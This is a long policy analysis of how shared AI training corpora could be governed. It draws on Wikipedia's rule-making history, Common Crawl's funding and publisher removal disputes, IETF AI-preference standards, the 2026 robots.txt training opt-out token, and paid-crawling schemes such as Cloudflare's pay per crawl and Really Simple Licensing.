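Wikipedia started with almost none of these procedures. Aaltonen and Lanzara (2015), in *Building Governance Capability in Online Social Production*, traced their development using nearly 350 million edits to the English edition and old versions of its policy pages. At first the problem was a lack of articles. Fewer than 3,000 accounts were active each month at the end of 2003. One of the oldest rules was that people made nervous by rules should ignore them. The software handled much of the governance by keeping every version of a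 page and letting anyone restore an earlier one.

As more people joined, talk pages were no longer enough. Editors voted for the three-revert rule in November 2004 to stop "edit wars", in which two sides repeatedly undo each other's work. They also developed a formal review for the best articles that applied the same standards across the encyclopedia. In 2005, a hoax biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed up from May to September, which embarrassed Wikipedia and showed that informal checking was missing serious errors.

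Monthly contributors to the English Wikipedia peaked at about 191,000 in March 2007. After that, editors had less material to add and more to protect, and new rules increasingly governed other means of control, such as automated programs, each of which a group of editors had to approve before it could run. Collective decisions also became slow. Software for holding back edits on selected pages appeared in 2007, but English editors didn't agree on a lasting policy for using it until 2012.

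Aaltonen and Lanzara point out that Wikipedia editors write policies with the same tools they use to write articles. A policy page has a public history, a talk page and an undo button, so anyone who has learned to edit can take part in governing. The steward of a training corpus could copy this fairly directly by keeping its filtering rules in a public, editable project that records who made each change and why.

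They also conclude that strict rules at the start would have driven people away and that too much openness later would have made Wikipedia unmanageable. This is plausible, but the history of one encyclopedia can't show what would have happened under different rules, and they describe their account as highly selective. The later rules may also have been stricter than necessary, given the link between rejected edits and newcomers leaving.

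### What AI crawlers changed

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of crawlers. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests, or about three and a half times as many expensive requests per page view as people. People mostly read popular pages, which are cheap to deliver because data centres near the readers keep copies. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres. The 65% figure is not a share of the total server bill, which also includes cheaper requests and fixed costs.

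In October 2025 the Foundation reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to AI answers and growing use of social media for information. The Foundation had just improved its detection of bots that pose as people, and found that many apparent readers in May and June had been bots. The 8% figure remains somewhat uncertain because better disguised bots would still be counted as people.

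Editor numbers don't show a similar shock. The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia fell by more than a third after 2007 and levelled off around 2014, years before ChatGPT. Causal studies of editing since ChatGPT's release have mixed results. The figure of 250,000 monthly contributors in 2026 covers all languages, so comparing it with the 2007 peak for English would hide the decline.

AI also makes the editors' work harder. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), a post on a copyright blog, cites a July 2026 *New York Times* report that chatbots repeat Wikipedia's content imperfectly and so pollute the sources the encyclopedia draws on. An editor might cite an article whose author got a wrong date from a chatbot. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Wikipedia banned AI-generated content from its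 pages in 2026, although editors still use AI tools to find plagiarism and vandalism. If volunteers can enforce the ban, they will maintain, without pay, a large supply of the human-written text that the economic models suggest AI developers will need.

### Free content, paid delivery

The Wikimedia Foundation lets anyone read, copy and download Wikipedia for free, but charges companies for delivery through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service provides a fast feed of changes, complete copies in a convenient format and a guarantee of reliable service. Charging for the articles themselves would have meant giving up the idea of free knowledge, and earlier contributors' licences would have made it difficult.

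By early 2026, the customers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. Smaller partners included the search engine Ecosia and Pleias, the company behind Common Corpus. The Foundation did not name OpenAI or Anthropic as customers.

Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before. This was 4.0% of the Foundation's revenue, and less than a seventh of what Reddit reportedly receives from Google each year. The paid service had 13 customers, some of which were on trial or paid in kind. Revenue has probably risen since, because Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity signed up in the year to January 2026. Wikimedia Enterprise now describes itself as self-sustaining and profitable, but donors still pay for most of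 the encyclopedia.

The free licence limits what the Foundation can charge. Suppose a company could collect and clean the articles itself for $2 million a year and would pay another $1 million for speed and reliability. It will pay at most $3 million for Enterprise, even if Wikipedia adds $100 million to the value of its chatbot. The Foundation can raise this limit by slowing heavy crawlers, which makes collecting the articles more expensive while the articles stay free. The same measures could slow down researchers and small developers, so the Foundation has to be careful.

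The Foundation is not currently short of money. The Signpost reported record revenue for 2024–25, and *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the consultancy Beutler Ink, puts the increase at $20 million. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) describes public anger that the Foundation keeps asking for more. The Foundation defends its appeals by pointing to the costs of infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

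The longer-term risk is that fewer readers will see the donation appeals. About $199 million, or 96% of the Foundation's revenue, came from outside Enterprise. If that fell by 8%, as page views did, the Foundation would lose about $16 million, nearly twice what Enterprise earned. Donations may not follow page views that closely, and so far they haven't.

Volunteers could also stop working. Beutler Ink's newsletter warned of a looming strike that could halt updates to Wikipedia. Enterprise customers pay partly for fresh articles, so a long strike would give editors some influence over AI companies. But it would hurt readers first, and most editors probably care too much about them to strike for long.

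### What the Foundation told the court

In October 2026 the Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the New York copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge accepted it on 6 November as one of 56 briefs from outside parties.

In *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, Rijo (2026) reports the Foundation's argument that training was probably fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Foundation also argues that merely copying a page with a crawler should not count as a "use" under copyright law. But when a chatbot fetches pages and reproduces passages from them in an answer, the Foundation thinks this is probably not fair use and that the company must follow the page's licence. Wikipedia's licence requires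 credit, and anyone who adapts the text must share the result on the same terms.

The Foundation accepts training partly because Wikipedia benefits from it. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Foundation told the court that language models help its volunteers with edits and help find personal information that people have posted illegally. The Foundation's concern about retrieval goes beyond its own readers. Wikipedia needs published sources, and the Foundation fears that if AI companies could reproduce anything they liked, publishers would close more of the web to everyone, including editors looking for sources.

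The distinction also fits where the Foundation has most to gain. *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft paper, reports that Wikipedia supplied 3% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 4.5% for Meta's first Llama. Wikipedia's share of the much larger Olmo 3 mix was tiny. Token counts understate Wikipedia's value, and other websites copy its articles. Still, leaving Wikipedia out of training would probably hurt a company less than it once did. A chatbot that answers questions about this week's events needs the current article, and a visible credit could bring some readers, and eventually new editors, to Wikipedia.

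Following the licence could be difficult even if the court agrees. A chatbot might combine a passage from Wikipedia with one from a newspaper, and the company can't release the newspaper's words under Wikipedia's terms. Copyright protects wording rather than facts, so a company might avoid the licence by having its chatbot restate a Wikipedia article in other words. *Commons Captured* notes that the licence has no mechanism for enforcing credit in AI output. The Foundation would have to rely on lawsuits or companies' cooperation.

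### Proteins and maps

The Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, has served AI developers well. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 200,000, all free to use. Journals and research funders require scientists to deposit the structures they publish, and specialist staff check each deposit. Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The deposit rule largely prevents underproduction, because scientists need to publish and can't easily do so without contributing. Nobody can put similar pressure on people who write recipes or forum posts, but funders could require the scientists they support to put openly licensed papers and data into a training corpus.

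Some large users of OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers started in 2004, also contribute to it. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft have paid people to add roads and buildings because they use the map in their own products. AI companies mostly lack this incentive to maintain Wikipedia. But paid editing can also let company priorities shape the map. Since 2018 the OpenStreetMap Foundation's guidelines have asked organised teams to disclose who they are and what they plan to edit. Companies can also work outside the project, as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom did in 2022 when they founded the Overture Maps Foundation, which combines OpenStreetMap data with other sources under its members' control. A shared training corpus could accept AI developers' labels and cleaning tools on similar terms, but it would need to limit their votes and be able to continue without them.

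### What would carry over to a web corpus

Wikipedia shows that hundreds of thousands of strangers can write and enforce rules for a shared body of text over 25 years. But people study it because it succeeded, so it can't tell us how often such attempts succeed. Even within Wikimedia, the methods don't guarantee a good result, since insiders captured the Croatian edition although it had the same software and the same Foundation behind it.

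They also depend on conditions that a web corpus mostly lacks. Wikipedia's editors can settle many disputes by checking whether a published source supports a claim, but no equally simple test shows whether a page belongs in a training corpus. A badly written forum post may be useless for teaching grammar but the best available source on repairing an old tractor. Contributors would have to agree on narrower questions that people can check, such as who wrote a page, whether its licence is genuine and whether it contains a known hazard.

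Mistakes are also much easier to fix on a wiki than in a training corpus. An editor can undo a bad change in seconds, and the next reader sees the correction. Publishing first and correcting later, as Wikipedia does, would be risky for a corpus because a steward can't recall models that developers have already trained on a bad release.

A shared corpus also needs people to maintain it. Wikipedia has about 250,000 monthly contributors, or one for every 270 articles. If a training corpus attracted the same number, each person would have to look after about 8,600 pages from Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, which is clearly too many, but only about 130 registered domains. Volunteers could therefore reasonably judge whole websites and leave individual pages to software, although this would work poorly for large platforms where millions of people post.

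So many people are unlikely to volunteer. Gustafson calls editing "basically a fun and oddly serious hobby", and checking strangers' websites for false licences sounds much less fun. The people who wrote the pages have little reason to help, since they never chose to join. The most likely volunteers are people who care about one part of the data, such as speakers of a small language or researchers in a particular field. Wikipedia's methods would suit these groups better than they would suit a single worldwide community.

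The steward of a corpus would also need more influence over AI companies than Wikipedia has. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports shared research systems, lists reasons for these companies to contribute voluntarily, such as keeping good sources online, retaining access for their crawlers and improving their public image. Most of these benefits would also go to companies that contributed nothing. The steward could reserve some benefits for contributors, such as early access to new releases or help finding poisoned documents, but the more useful those benefits are for safety, the stronger the case for giving them to everyone.

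## Common Crawl as a case of a shared web corpus

Common Crawl, which has run since 2007 on a very small budget, is the nearest thing to an open web-scale training corpus. It gives everything it makes to everyone, including AI companies that contribute nothing. The people who wrote the pages it collects have almost no say in how it works, and since 2023 news publishers have been trying to get their articles removed.

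### From a founder's project to GPT-3

Gil Elbaz co-founded a start-up that Google bought in 2003 for $102 million. He left Google in 2007 and set up Common Crawl the same year, to give everyone the kind of web data that only large search engines had. According to Card's *Financing Common Crawl*, the project was offering data to download by 2011. For years most of its users were researchers. For a 2013 paper, for example, researchers searched the archive for matching text in different languages to train translation software, and found much of it on hotel booking sites.

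The first large language model that Card knows to have used the archive was Grover, which researchers built in 2019 to write and detect fake news. RoBERTa, T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3 followed. In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that *The New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training mix at 60%. Tobitt also quotes a 2024 report in which the Mozilla Foundation argued that generative AI in its current form would probably not have been possible without Common Crawl. That may be too strong. OpenAI had collected the data for GPT-2 itself by following links on Reddit, and could presumably have built a bigger crawler, though university researchers would have found that much harder.

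Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt and doesn't log in to websites. Common Crawl (2025) estimates that it could visit over a trillion pages, so the 2.14 billion in its August 2026 crawl were about 0.2% of them. Each crawl is a sample of the web and may not be representative. Until March 2025, the crawler kept only the first mebibyte (slightly more than a megabyte) of each file. The limit is now five mebibytes, which still cuts off the longest documents. In its submission to a British government consultation, Common Crawl said the whole archive held over 250 billion pages and 10 petabytes (about 10 million gigabytes) of data.

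### Who pays for it

Elbaz paid for nearly all of this until recently. Card found that Elbaz's family foundation gave about $4 million up to 2022 and that Microsoft gave $155,000, with no other donors. How much AI companies have given since then is disputed. In *Setting the Record Straight* (November 2025), Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta, called donations from organisations that include AI companies "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for publishers, claims that over 60% of the money donated in 2024 came from donors close to AI companies or data brokers, citing the tax filings in its letter to Common Crawl, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026).

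Those filings mostly settle the question. The table combines figures from Common Crawl's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2023 and Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a compilation of non-profits' tax records.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $451,447 | $1,297,813 | $1,467,641 |
| Spending | $170,140 | $600,149 | $1,326,638 |
| From Elbaz's foundation | $450,000 (nearly all) | $500,000 (39%) | $500,000 (34%) |
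| From AI companies | None reported | $500,000 from Anthropic and OpenAI (39%) | Over 60%, by the Alliance's wider count |

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI together gave as much as Elbaz, and their money would have covered 83% of that year's spending. Skrenta's description is therefore wrong for 2023, although it fits the years before. The Alliance's 60% figure is plausible, since Elbaz supplied only a third of the 2024 total, but it includes money from data brokers and the Schmidt Foundation, which a former head of Google set up. From Common Crawl's start to the end of 2024, Elbaz gave roughly 70% of all the money.

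Skrenta could reply that operating needs include storage, which Amazon provides through a sponsorship programme for open data. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing 10 petabytes would cost $2.4 million a year, more than Common Crawl spends on everything else. But Amazon also develops AI, so counting its help would increase the AI industry's share. Skrenta also writes that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects or removes. The filings can't confirm or refute that, but they suggest growing dependence. In 2023 Common Crawl could have paid its bills without Anthropic and OpenAI, since its other income was about $798,000. In 2024, if the Alliance's count is right, donors with no close ties to AI companies or data brokers gave less than $590,000, under half of what Common Crawl spent.

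The organisation has grown from a very small base. Its 2023 filing lists three unpaid directors and no employee earning over $50,000. By 2024, according to data from the next filing on the website Siviq, it paid Skrenta and a chief technology officer about $175,000 each, and also had a programme manager and a part-time finance chief. The only unpaid directors listed were Elbaz, who was president, and Eva Ho.

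### The removal dispute

*The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for Danish publishers, made a similar request a year later. PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". In September 2025 Common Crawl published an opt-out registry, a public list of websites whose owners had sent it legal requests, so that users of the archive would know which sites had opted out.

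On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who found that articles from *The New York Times* and the Danish publishers were still in the archive. The content files showed no changes since 2016. Reisner accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers and of supplying AI companies with paywalled articles.

Skrenta denied both charges the same day. He wrote that Common Crawl had never claimed its removals were instant or complete. He said it can't edit its archive files after publication, so it leaves the unwanted pages out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its public search tools. When those tools show "no captures" for a site, the archive files may still contain its pages.

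Nobody outside Common Crawl can tell whether it meant to mislead anyone. But a publisher that had asked for removal, heard that it was half done and then got "no captures" from the search tool would naturally think the articles were gone. The lawyer's 50% figure could be consistent with the unchanged files if "removed" meant "hidden from the search tool". Hiding pages hardly affects AI developers, because they tend to download whole files instead of looking up individual pages.

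The disagreement about paywalls is partly about what it means to go behind one. Many news sites send the full article to every visitor, then run a script in the browser that covers it up for anyone without a subscription. CCBot doesn't run the script, so it receives the text without logging in or breaking anything. This is why Skrenta can say that it doesn't go behind paywalls while Reisner says that it collects paid articles. Publishers do have defences, contrary to what PPC Land says. They can disallow CCBot in robots.txt or have the server check for a subscription before it sends the text, though neither removes what CCBot has already copied.

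In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance wrote to Skrenta, adding 20 publishers to the registry. It reported that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals, and asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request and ban all use of the archive for AI. The Alliance's entry in the registry now covers more than 900 websites.

The Alliance's list includes Fandom, formerly Wikia, which hosts the volunteer-written wikis that Shaw and Hill studied. Fandom withdrew its main address "and all of its subdomains", which covers every wiki it hosts. The company made the request, and the volunteers who wrote the pages may never have heard about it. Publishers are right that Common Crawl never asked writers for permission, but a company can also opt out without asking the writers.

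Digital Content Next, another publishers' association, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. Its lawyers argue that copyright holders don't have to opt out, so Common Crawl should have asked permission before copying anything. They are also considering whether Common Crawl's statements about removing content amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. That claim could be more dangerous because it depends on what Common Crawl told publishers, not on whether the law allows copying for AI training.

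Since then *The New York Times* and some regional newspapers have sued a different intermediary, Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that they accuse Brave of selling scraped news to AI companies. Press Gazette's running list of AI lawsuits, Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, headlined the case on 2 November 2026. Common Crawl gives its data away, which may make it a less attractive target. But it spent $2,168 on legal fees in 2024 and ended the year with about $1.5 million, so a long lawsuit could ruin it even if it won.

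### Why deletion is slow

Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. Each file holds thousands of page captures placed end to end, and a separate index records where each capture starts. Cutting a page out of the middle would shift every later capture, so the index would point to the wrong places. To delete one page properly, staff have to write a new copy of the whole file without it and correct the index. Removing a newspaper's articles would mean doing this for many files in each of more than a hundred crawls. Researchers who used the original files would also be unable to repeat their work exactly.

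This explains a delay, but it doesn't make deletion impossible. Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time, and it could drop every site on the registry in one rewrite of the archive. Collecting requests and processing them together would be sensible. If Common Crawl had scheduled rewrites, even once a year, publishers would at least have known what to expect. It probably couldn't have paid for a rewrite on its 2022 budget of $170,140, though it had more to spend by 2024.

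Even complete deletion from Common Crawl would come too late for most purposes, because developers have already downloaded the files and filtered corpora such as C4 contain their own copies.

### Who should honour a refusal

Common Crawl told the British government that whoever trains a model should be responsible for honouring AI opt-outs, because an archive also serves people who have nothing to do with AI. The submission also argued that a right to read should include a right to analyse by computer, and it supported attribution and fair compensation for creators. There is a good case for placing the opt-out duty on whoever trains the model. A historian can use a newspaper's old pages without affecting its licensing business, and deleting them from the archive to stop OpenAI from using them would remove them for the historian too.

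For the arrangement to work, though, the archive would have to pass the duty on to its users. According to the News/Media Alliance, the registry records that owners have asked to be left out of the crawls but includes no instruction to users to leave their pages alone. Common Crawl could easily add that instruction to its terms. It would be hard to enforce against someone who had already downloaded the files, but a careful developer would probably comply, and a publisher could cite the terms against one who didn't.

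Common Crawl's terms require users to cover its costs if their AI work leads to a legal claim. The Alliance treats this as a tacit admission that the use is unlawful. The clause is weak evidence of that, since organisations write such clauses to protect themselves from unfounded lawsuits as well as valid ones. But it does move the risk onto users, and a university laboratory can bear it much less easily than Google can.

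The Alliance's main demand, a ban on all AI use, has a similar problem. Large companies run their own crawlers and can buy licences, so a ban would most hurt developers who can do neither.

### Common Crawl against the design principles

| Design principle | Met? | The fact behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly | Public indexes list most of what each crawl contains, but anyone may use it |
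| Rules that fit local conditions | Partly | Each site writes its own robots.txt rules for CCBot, but heavy users owe nothing |
| Those under the rules can help change them | No | A small board and paid executives decide, and neither sites nor users have a vote |
| Outside authorities respect the community's right to make rules | Partly | The US tax authority has recognised the foundation since 2009, but publishers contest its right to copy |
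| Monitoring | Partly | Outsiders can inspect the files, as Reisner did, but nobody checks what users do with them |
| Graduated sanctions | No | There is no scale of penalties for a developer who ignores the registry |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | No | An email is free, but some requests have gone unresolved for over two and a half years |
| Nested layers of organisation | No | Associations submit opt-outs for their members but have no role inside the organisation |

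Common Crawl fully meets none of the eight principles, yet it has lasted nearly two decades. In the forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that Baggio and colleagues compared, communities with so few of the principles usually failed.

Common Crawl probably survived because it never faced the problems that the principles for governing a commons solve. Downloading the archive doesn't use it up, so nobody had to ration it. A wealthy founder funded the project, so it didn't have to persuade users to contribute. Most website owners didn't object, because copying did them little harm until chatbots arrived. Common Crawl's survival is evidence that a patron can sustain a shared corpus while nobody objects, which is a much weaker claim than saying a community can govern one.

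Website owners now object to crawling, and news publishers block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, more often than they block any AI company's. If Common Crawl had given publishers a say in its decisions, they might have agreed on a removal schedule, or on separate terms for research and AI, before publishers turned to robots.txt and lawyers. But some publishers would still want to sell the text that Common Crawl collects, even if they had a seat on its board.

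By the definition this kind of analysis uses, Common Crawl is a well-kept open-access resource and not a commons. It has a steward, documentation and rules, but no defined community that helps to make those rules. Site owners do have some real power, because they can use robots.txt to refuse crawling and can comment on Common Crawl's registry. Neither option gives them any influence over what happens to pages already in the archive. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) recommended more transparent and inclusive governance, along with a rule that AI developers must credit Common Crawl when they use it. Such a rule would also help with monitoring, because publishers could see which models had used the archive.

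### What would disappear if it closed

The largest AI companies would lose the least if Common Crawl closed, because they have their own crawlers and presumably keep copies of the old files. The closure would hurt those who build models in the open. Olmo 3's web text, FineWeb, C4 and many other public corpora came from Common Crawl's archives. These corpora would survive but slowly go out of date, and the newest public model might lack any information about the past few years.

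Many of the people affected don't build AI. Skrenta lists research on misinformation, linguistics and public health among the uses of the archive. Search Engine World's *What is the Common Crawl Database* describes how search-marketing firms use Common Crawl's maps of links between websites, the largest of which covers 481.6 million hosts.

Websites could suffer too, including some that now refuse CCBot, because one shared crawl replaces many separate ones. If 50 small developers each had to collect 2.14 billion pages, they would make 107 billion requests instead of 2.14 billion, many of them from worse-behaved crawlers. Publishers would also find it harder to learn what AI companies train on, because outsiders can search Common Crawl's files, as they could with LAION-5B, but can't search a company's private crawl.

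Funding would be the easiest part of Common Crawl to replace. Donors gave it about $7 million in total through the end of 2024, less than Wikimedia Enterprise earns in a year. A successor would still need someone to store petabytes of data for free. It would also have to contend from the start with websites that now refuse to be crawled, whereas Common Crawl collected most of its archive before anyone thought to object.

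## Preference signals and paid crawling in use

A successor to Common Crawl would need website owners and AI developers to agree on who may take which pages, and under what conditions. Since early 2025 they have been negotiating part of such an agreement at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard. After nearly two years they have provisionally defined two terms. Meanwhile, four large developers have backed a separate opt-out, and other companies have started selling access to pages.

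### Two terms in two years

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and the chairs judge when participants have reached "rough consensus". The AI Preferences group writes standards for preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of how content may be used, and leaves enforcement to others. Its charter, which appears in minutes from the IETF (2025), covers preferences about AI "model development, deployment, and use".

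The group is working on two documents. The vocabulary draft defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse, and the attachment draft specifies where the owner states these preferences, for example in a new kind of line in robots.txt. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) gives a short notation for them. An owner who writes `train-ai=n, search=y` asks developers not to train generative AI on a page but lets search engines list it. If the owner writes nothing, the preference is "unknown", and each developer decides how to treat it.

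The vocabulary shrank as the talks went on.

| Version | Uses an owner could allow or refuse |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| August 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025 proposal | Foundation model training, AI output, search, and possibly a catch-all |
| December 2025 | Foundation model production, search |
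| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

The first major dispute was over "AI use", a term for giving a page to an already trained model, as when a chatbot looks something up. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) gives an insider's account, since Open Future wrote the original proposal and its Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary. Publishers wanted the term because they expect to make money from this kind of use. Opponents replied that it would also cover tools that caption pages for disabled people, and they feared that lawmakers would make the preferences binding. In August 2025 the chairs saw no path to agreement and told the editors to remove the term.

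The draft also failed its "last call", the check for consensus before a working group submits a document. An AI-generated IETF (2025) summary of the November 2025 sessions describes the group as "back to square one", with a new deadline of August 2026. Participants at those sessions couldn't agree on the catch-all term "automated processing" either, again partly because of accessibility tools.

"Search" was hard for a different reason. Owners wanted to refuse AI training and still appear in search results. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) reports that a search company at the October 2025 meeting confirmed that ordinary search relies heavily on AI trained on the pages it indexes. A site that refused all AI training might therefore have dropped out of search. Participants disagreed so much about the meaning of "search" that they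 used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

Under Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft, a search engine may train AI on a page if the owner allows search and the AI serves only the search engine. Results must link to the page, any excerpts must help people judge whether the page is relevant, and AI summaries don't count as search. The definition of training has changed more. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a strong preference for covering AI models in general, but the August draft covers only models that generate synthetic content, so training a spam filter on a page would no longer count.

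Keller and Thomson marked that draft as lacking consensus, so the group missed its deadline. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that participants have since provisionally agreed on most of both definitions. They still disagree about chatbots that look up information. In April, publishers complained of chatbots that combined instructions from several sites into "Frankenstein recipes".

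Deciding by consensus tends to favour whoever is content to have no rule, which here includes companies that already fetch pages for their chatbots. These companies opposed the broad terms, but so did advocates for disabled readers, researchers and the public. A private deal between publishers and AI companies might have ignored those advocates.

### The October 2026 token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal that covers only training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

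```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use where robots.txt normally names a crawler. The lines ask every participating developer not to train generative AI on the site, except on pages under /press-kit/. As usual, the rule with the longest matching path applies. Kelley stresses in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the proposal adds no new grammar, so existing software can read it. Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the double underscore makes a crawler unlikely to mistake the token for its own name.

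Rules addressed to all crawlers don't count as a preference about training. A site that excludes every crawler has therefore expressed no such preference, which matters if a developer gets the site's pages from somebody else's copy.

| Company | What it has promised | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | To honour the token, plus a separate signal for pages used in AI answers | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | To treat a refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended, its own AI control | Early 2027 |
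| OpenAI | To honour the token alongside its existing controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Kelley told the IETF list that work had begun | No date |
| Meta | Nothing specific | None |

The same three lines will have different effects at different companies. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, the Gemini app's use of web pages to answer questions. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's statement that sites allowing Google-Extended can appear in those answers. But *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) finds no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding, so an owner who wants to appear in Gemini's answers must accept training too. Google's AI search summaries have a separate opt-out. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that it arrived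 without the click data owners need to decide whether to use it.

Microsoft lets owners answer the two questions separately, but it is withdrawing an older control. Since 2023, site owners have been able to restrict Microsoft's AI by marking pages "NoArchive" or "NoCache". On 1 March 2027, those marks will stop working for this purpose, and pages without a new preference will default to allowing grounding. Sasson warns owners who convert their pages gradually that once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old marks on all the other pages.

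The token also doesn't restrict crawling. A crawler can still fetch a page as long as the page is left out of training, so sites that object to server load still need to block crawlers by name. The token doesn't cover search either. Cooper finds this striking because Google and Microsoft run nearly all web search and could have given owners a simple way to allow search but refuse training.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, calls the token "window dressing". He noted that the companies haven't promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). A developer could therefore honour the token in its own crawling and buy the same page from a scraper. Even so, Bannister sees some value in the token as one more control. It should also save owners from updating a long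 list of crawler names.

### Who took part and who is bound

Kelley's proposal has no official status. Anyone can submit such a proposal, and Cooper notes that the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper argues that Kelley's may still become the standard in practice, because site owners will use whatever signals the largest search and AI companies read. The IETF group could then approve a different method that few people use.

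Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told Digiday the companies' joint announcement was "the antithesis" of how standards should develop. Google replies that the proposal reflects feedback from publishers, civil society and regulators. Both descriptions could be accurate, since companies can ask for comments without giving anyone else a say in the decision. Under Ostrom's principles, the people subject to a rule should help change it. Here the four heaviest users decided which uses the token covers and when it starts, and each can change its own policy, as Microsoft has just done.

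The IETF group is more open, but it doesn't represent most website owners either, and most of them have probably never heard of it. Cooper writes that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have participated actively and OpenAI very little. Publishers, campaigners and at least one small blogger have also joined. Remote participation is free, but three-day meetings in Toronto or Zürich are easier to attend for people whose employers pay for their time.

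The standard will not bind anyone. Keller and Thomson say that anyone who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. The December 2025 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) listed good reasons to ignore a preference, including research, preservation and accessibility, but they have since dropped the list. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI have promised to follow machine-readable preferences, so the law may give these signals more force than the IETF does.

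The draft also doesn't require anyone to show whether a preference came from a writer, a publisher or a web platform's default setting. If two signals conflict and nothing else settles the matter, the more restrictive one applies. A platform's refusal could therefore override the choice of a writer who wanted to contribute to a shared corpus. The corpus's steward would need a way for writers to confirm their own choices, and platforms would have to accept it.

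### Charging for access

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, made blocking AI crawlers the default for new sites and began a private test of "pay per crawl". When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can respond with a price instead of the page. If the crawler accepts the price and requests the page again, Cloudflare serves it, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. The owner sets one price for the whole site and can let chosen crawlers in free. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, so an impostor can't charge its requests to another operator.

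Paid crawling removes the need to negotiate millions of separate contracts, but many owners still each set their own price. If every page in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had cost a tenth of a cent, the crawl would have cost $2.14 million, more than the organisation's total spending in 2024. Many developers could split that cost by sharing a corpus, but publishers would probably charge more for a copy that others may use.

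Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers launched in September 2025, lets a site link its robots.txt to a file of licence terms. The site's owner can offer pages free, ask for credit, or charge for each crawl or each AI answer that uses the page. The RSL Collective offers to bargain for its members as a group, as music-rights societies do. In the economic models, collective bargaining can lower or raise the total price, depending on whether one source can replace another, and RSL will probably have both effects.

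Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, proposed CC signals in June 2025. The owner of a collection uses them to ask AI developers to give something back for using it. The owner always asks for credit, and can also ask a developer to give money or help to the collection, support the wider commons, or make its AI open. CC signals come closer than the other schemes to Ostrom's principle that benefits should match contributions. But Creative Commons designed them to work mainly through social norms, which depend on people noticing when someone breaks them. It's also hard to say how much a developer that used ten million collections should fairly contribute.

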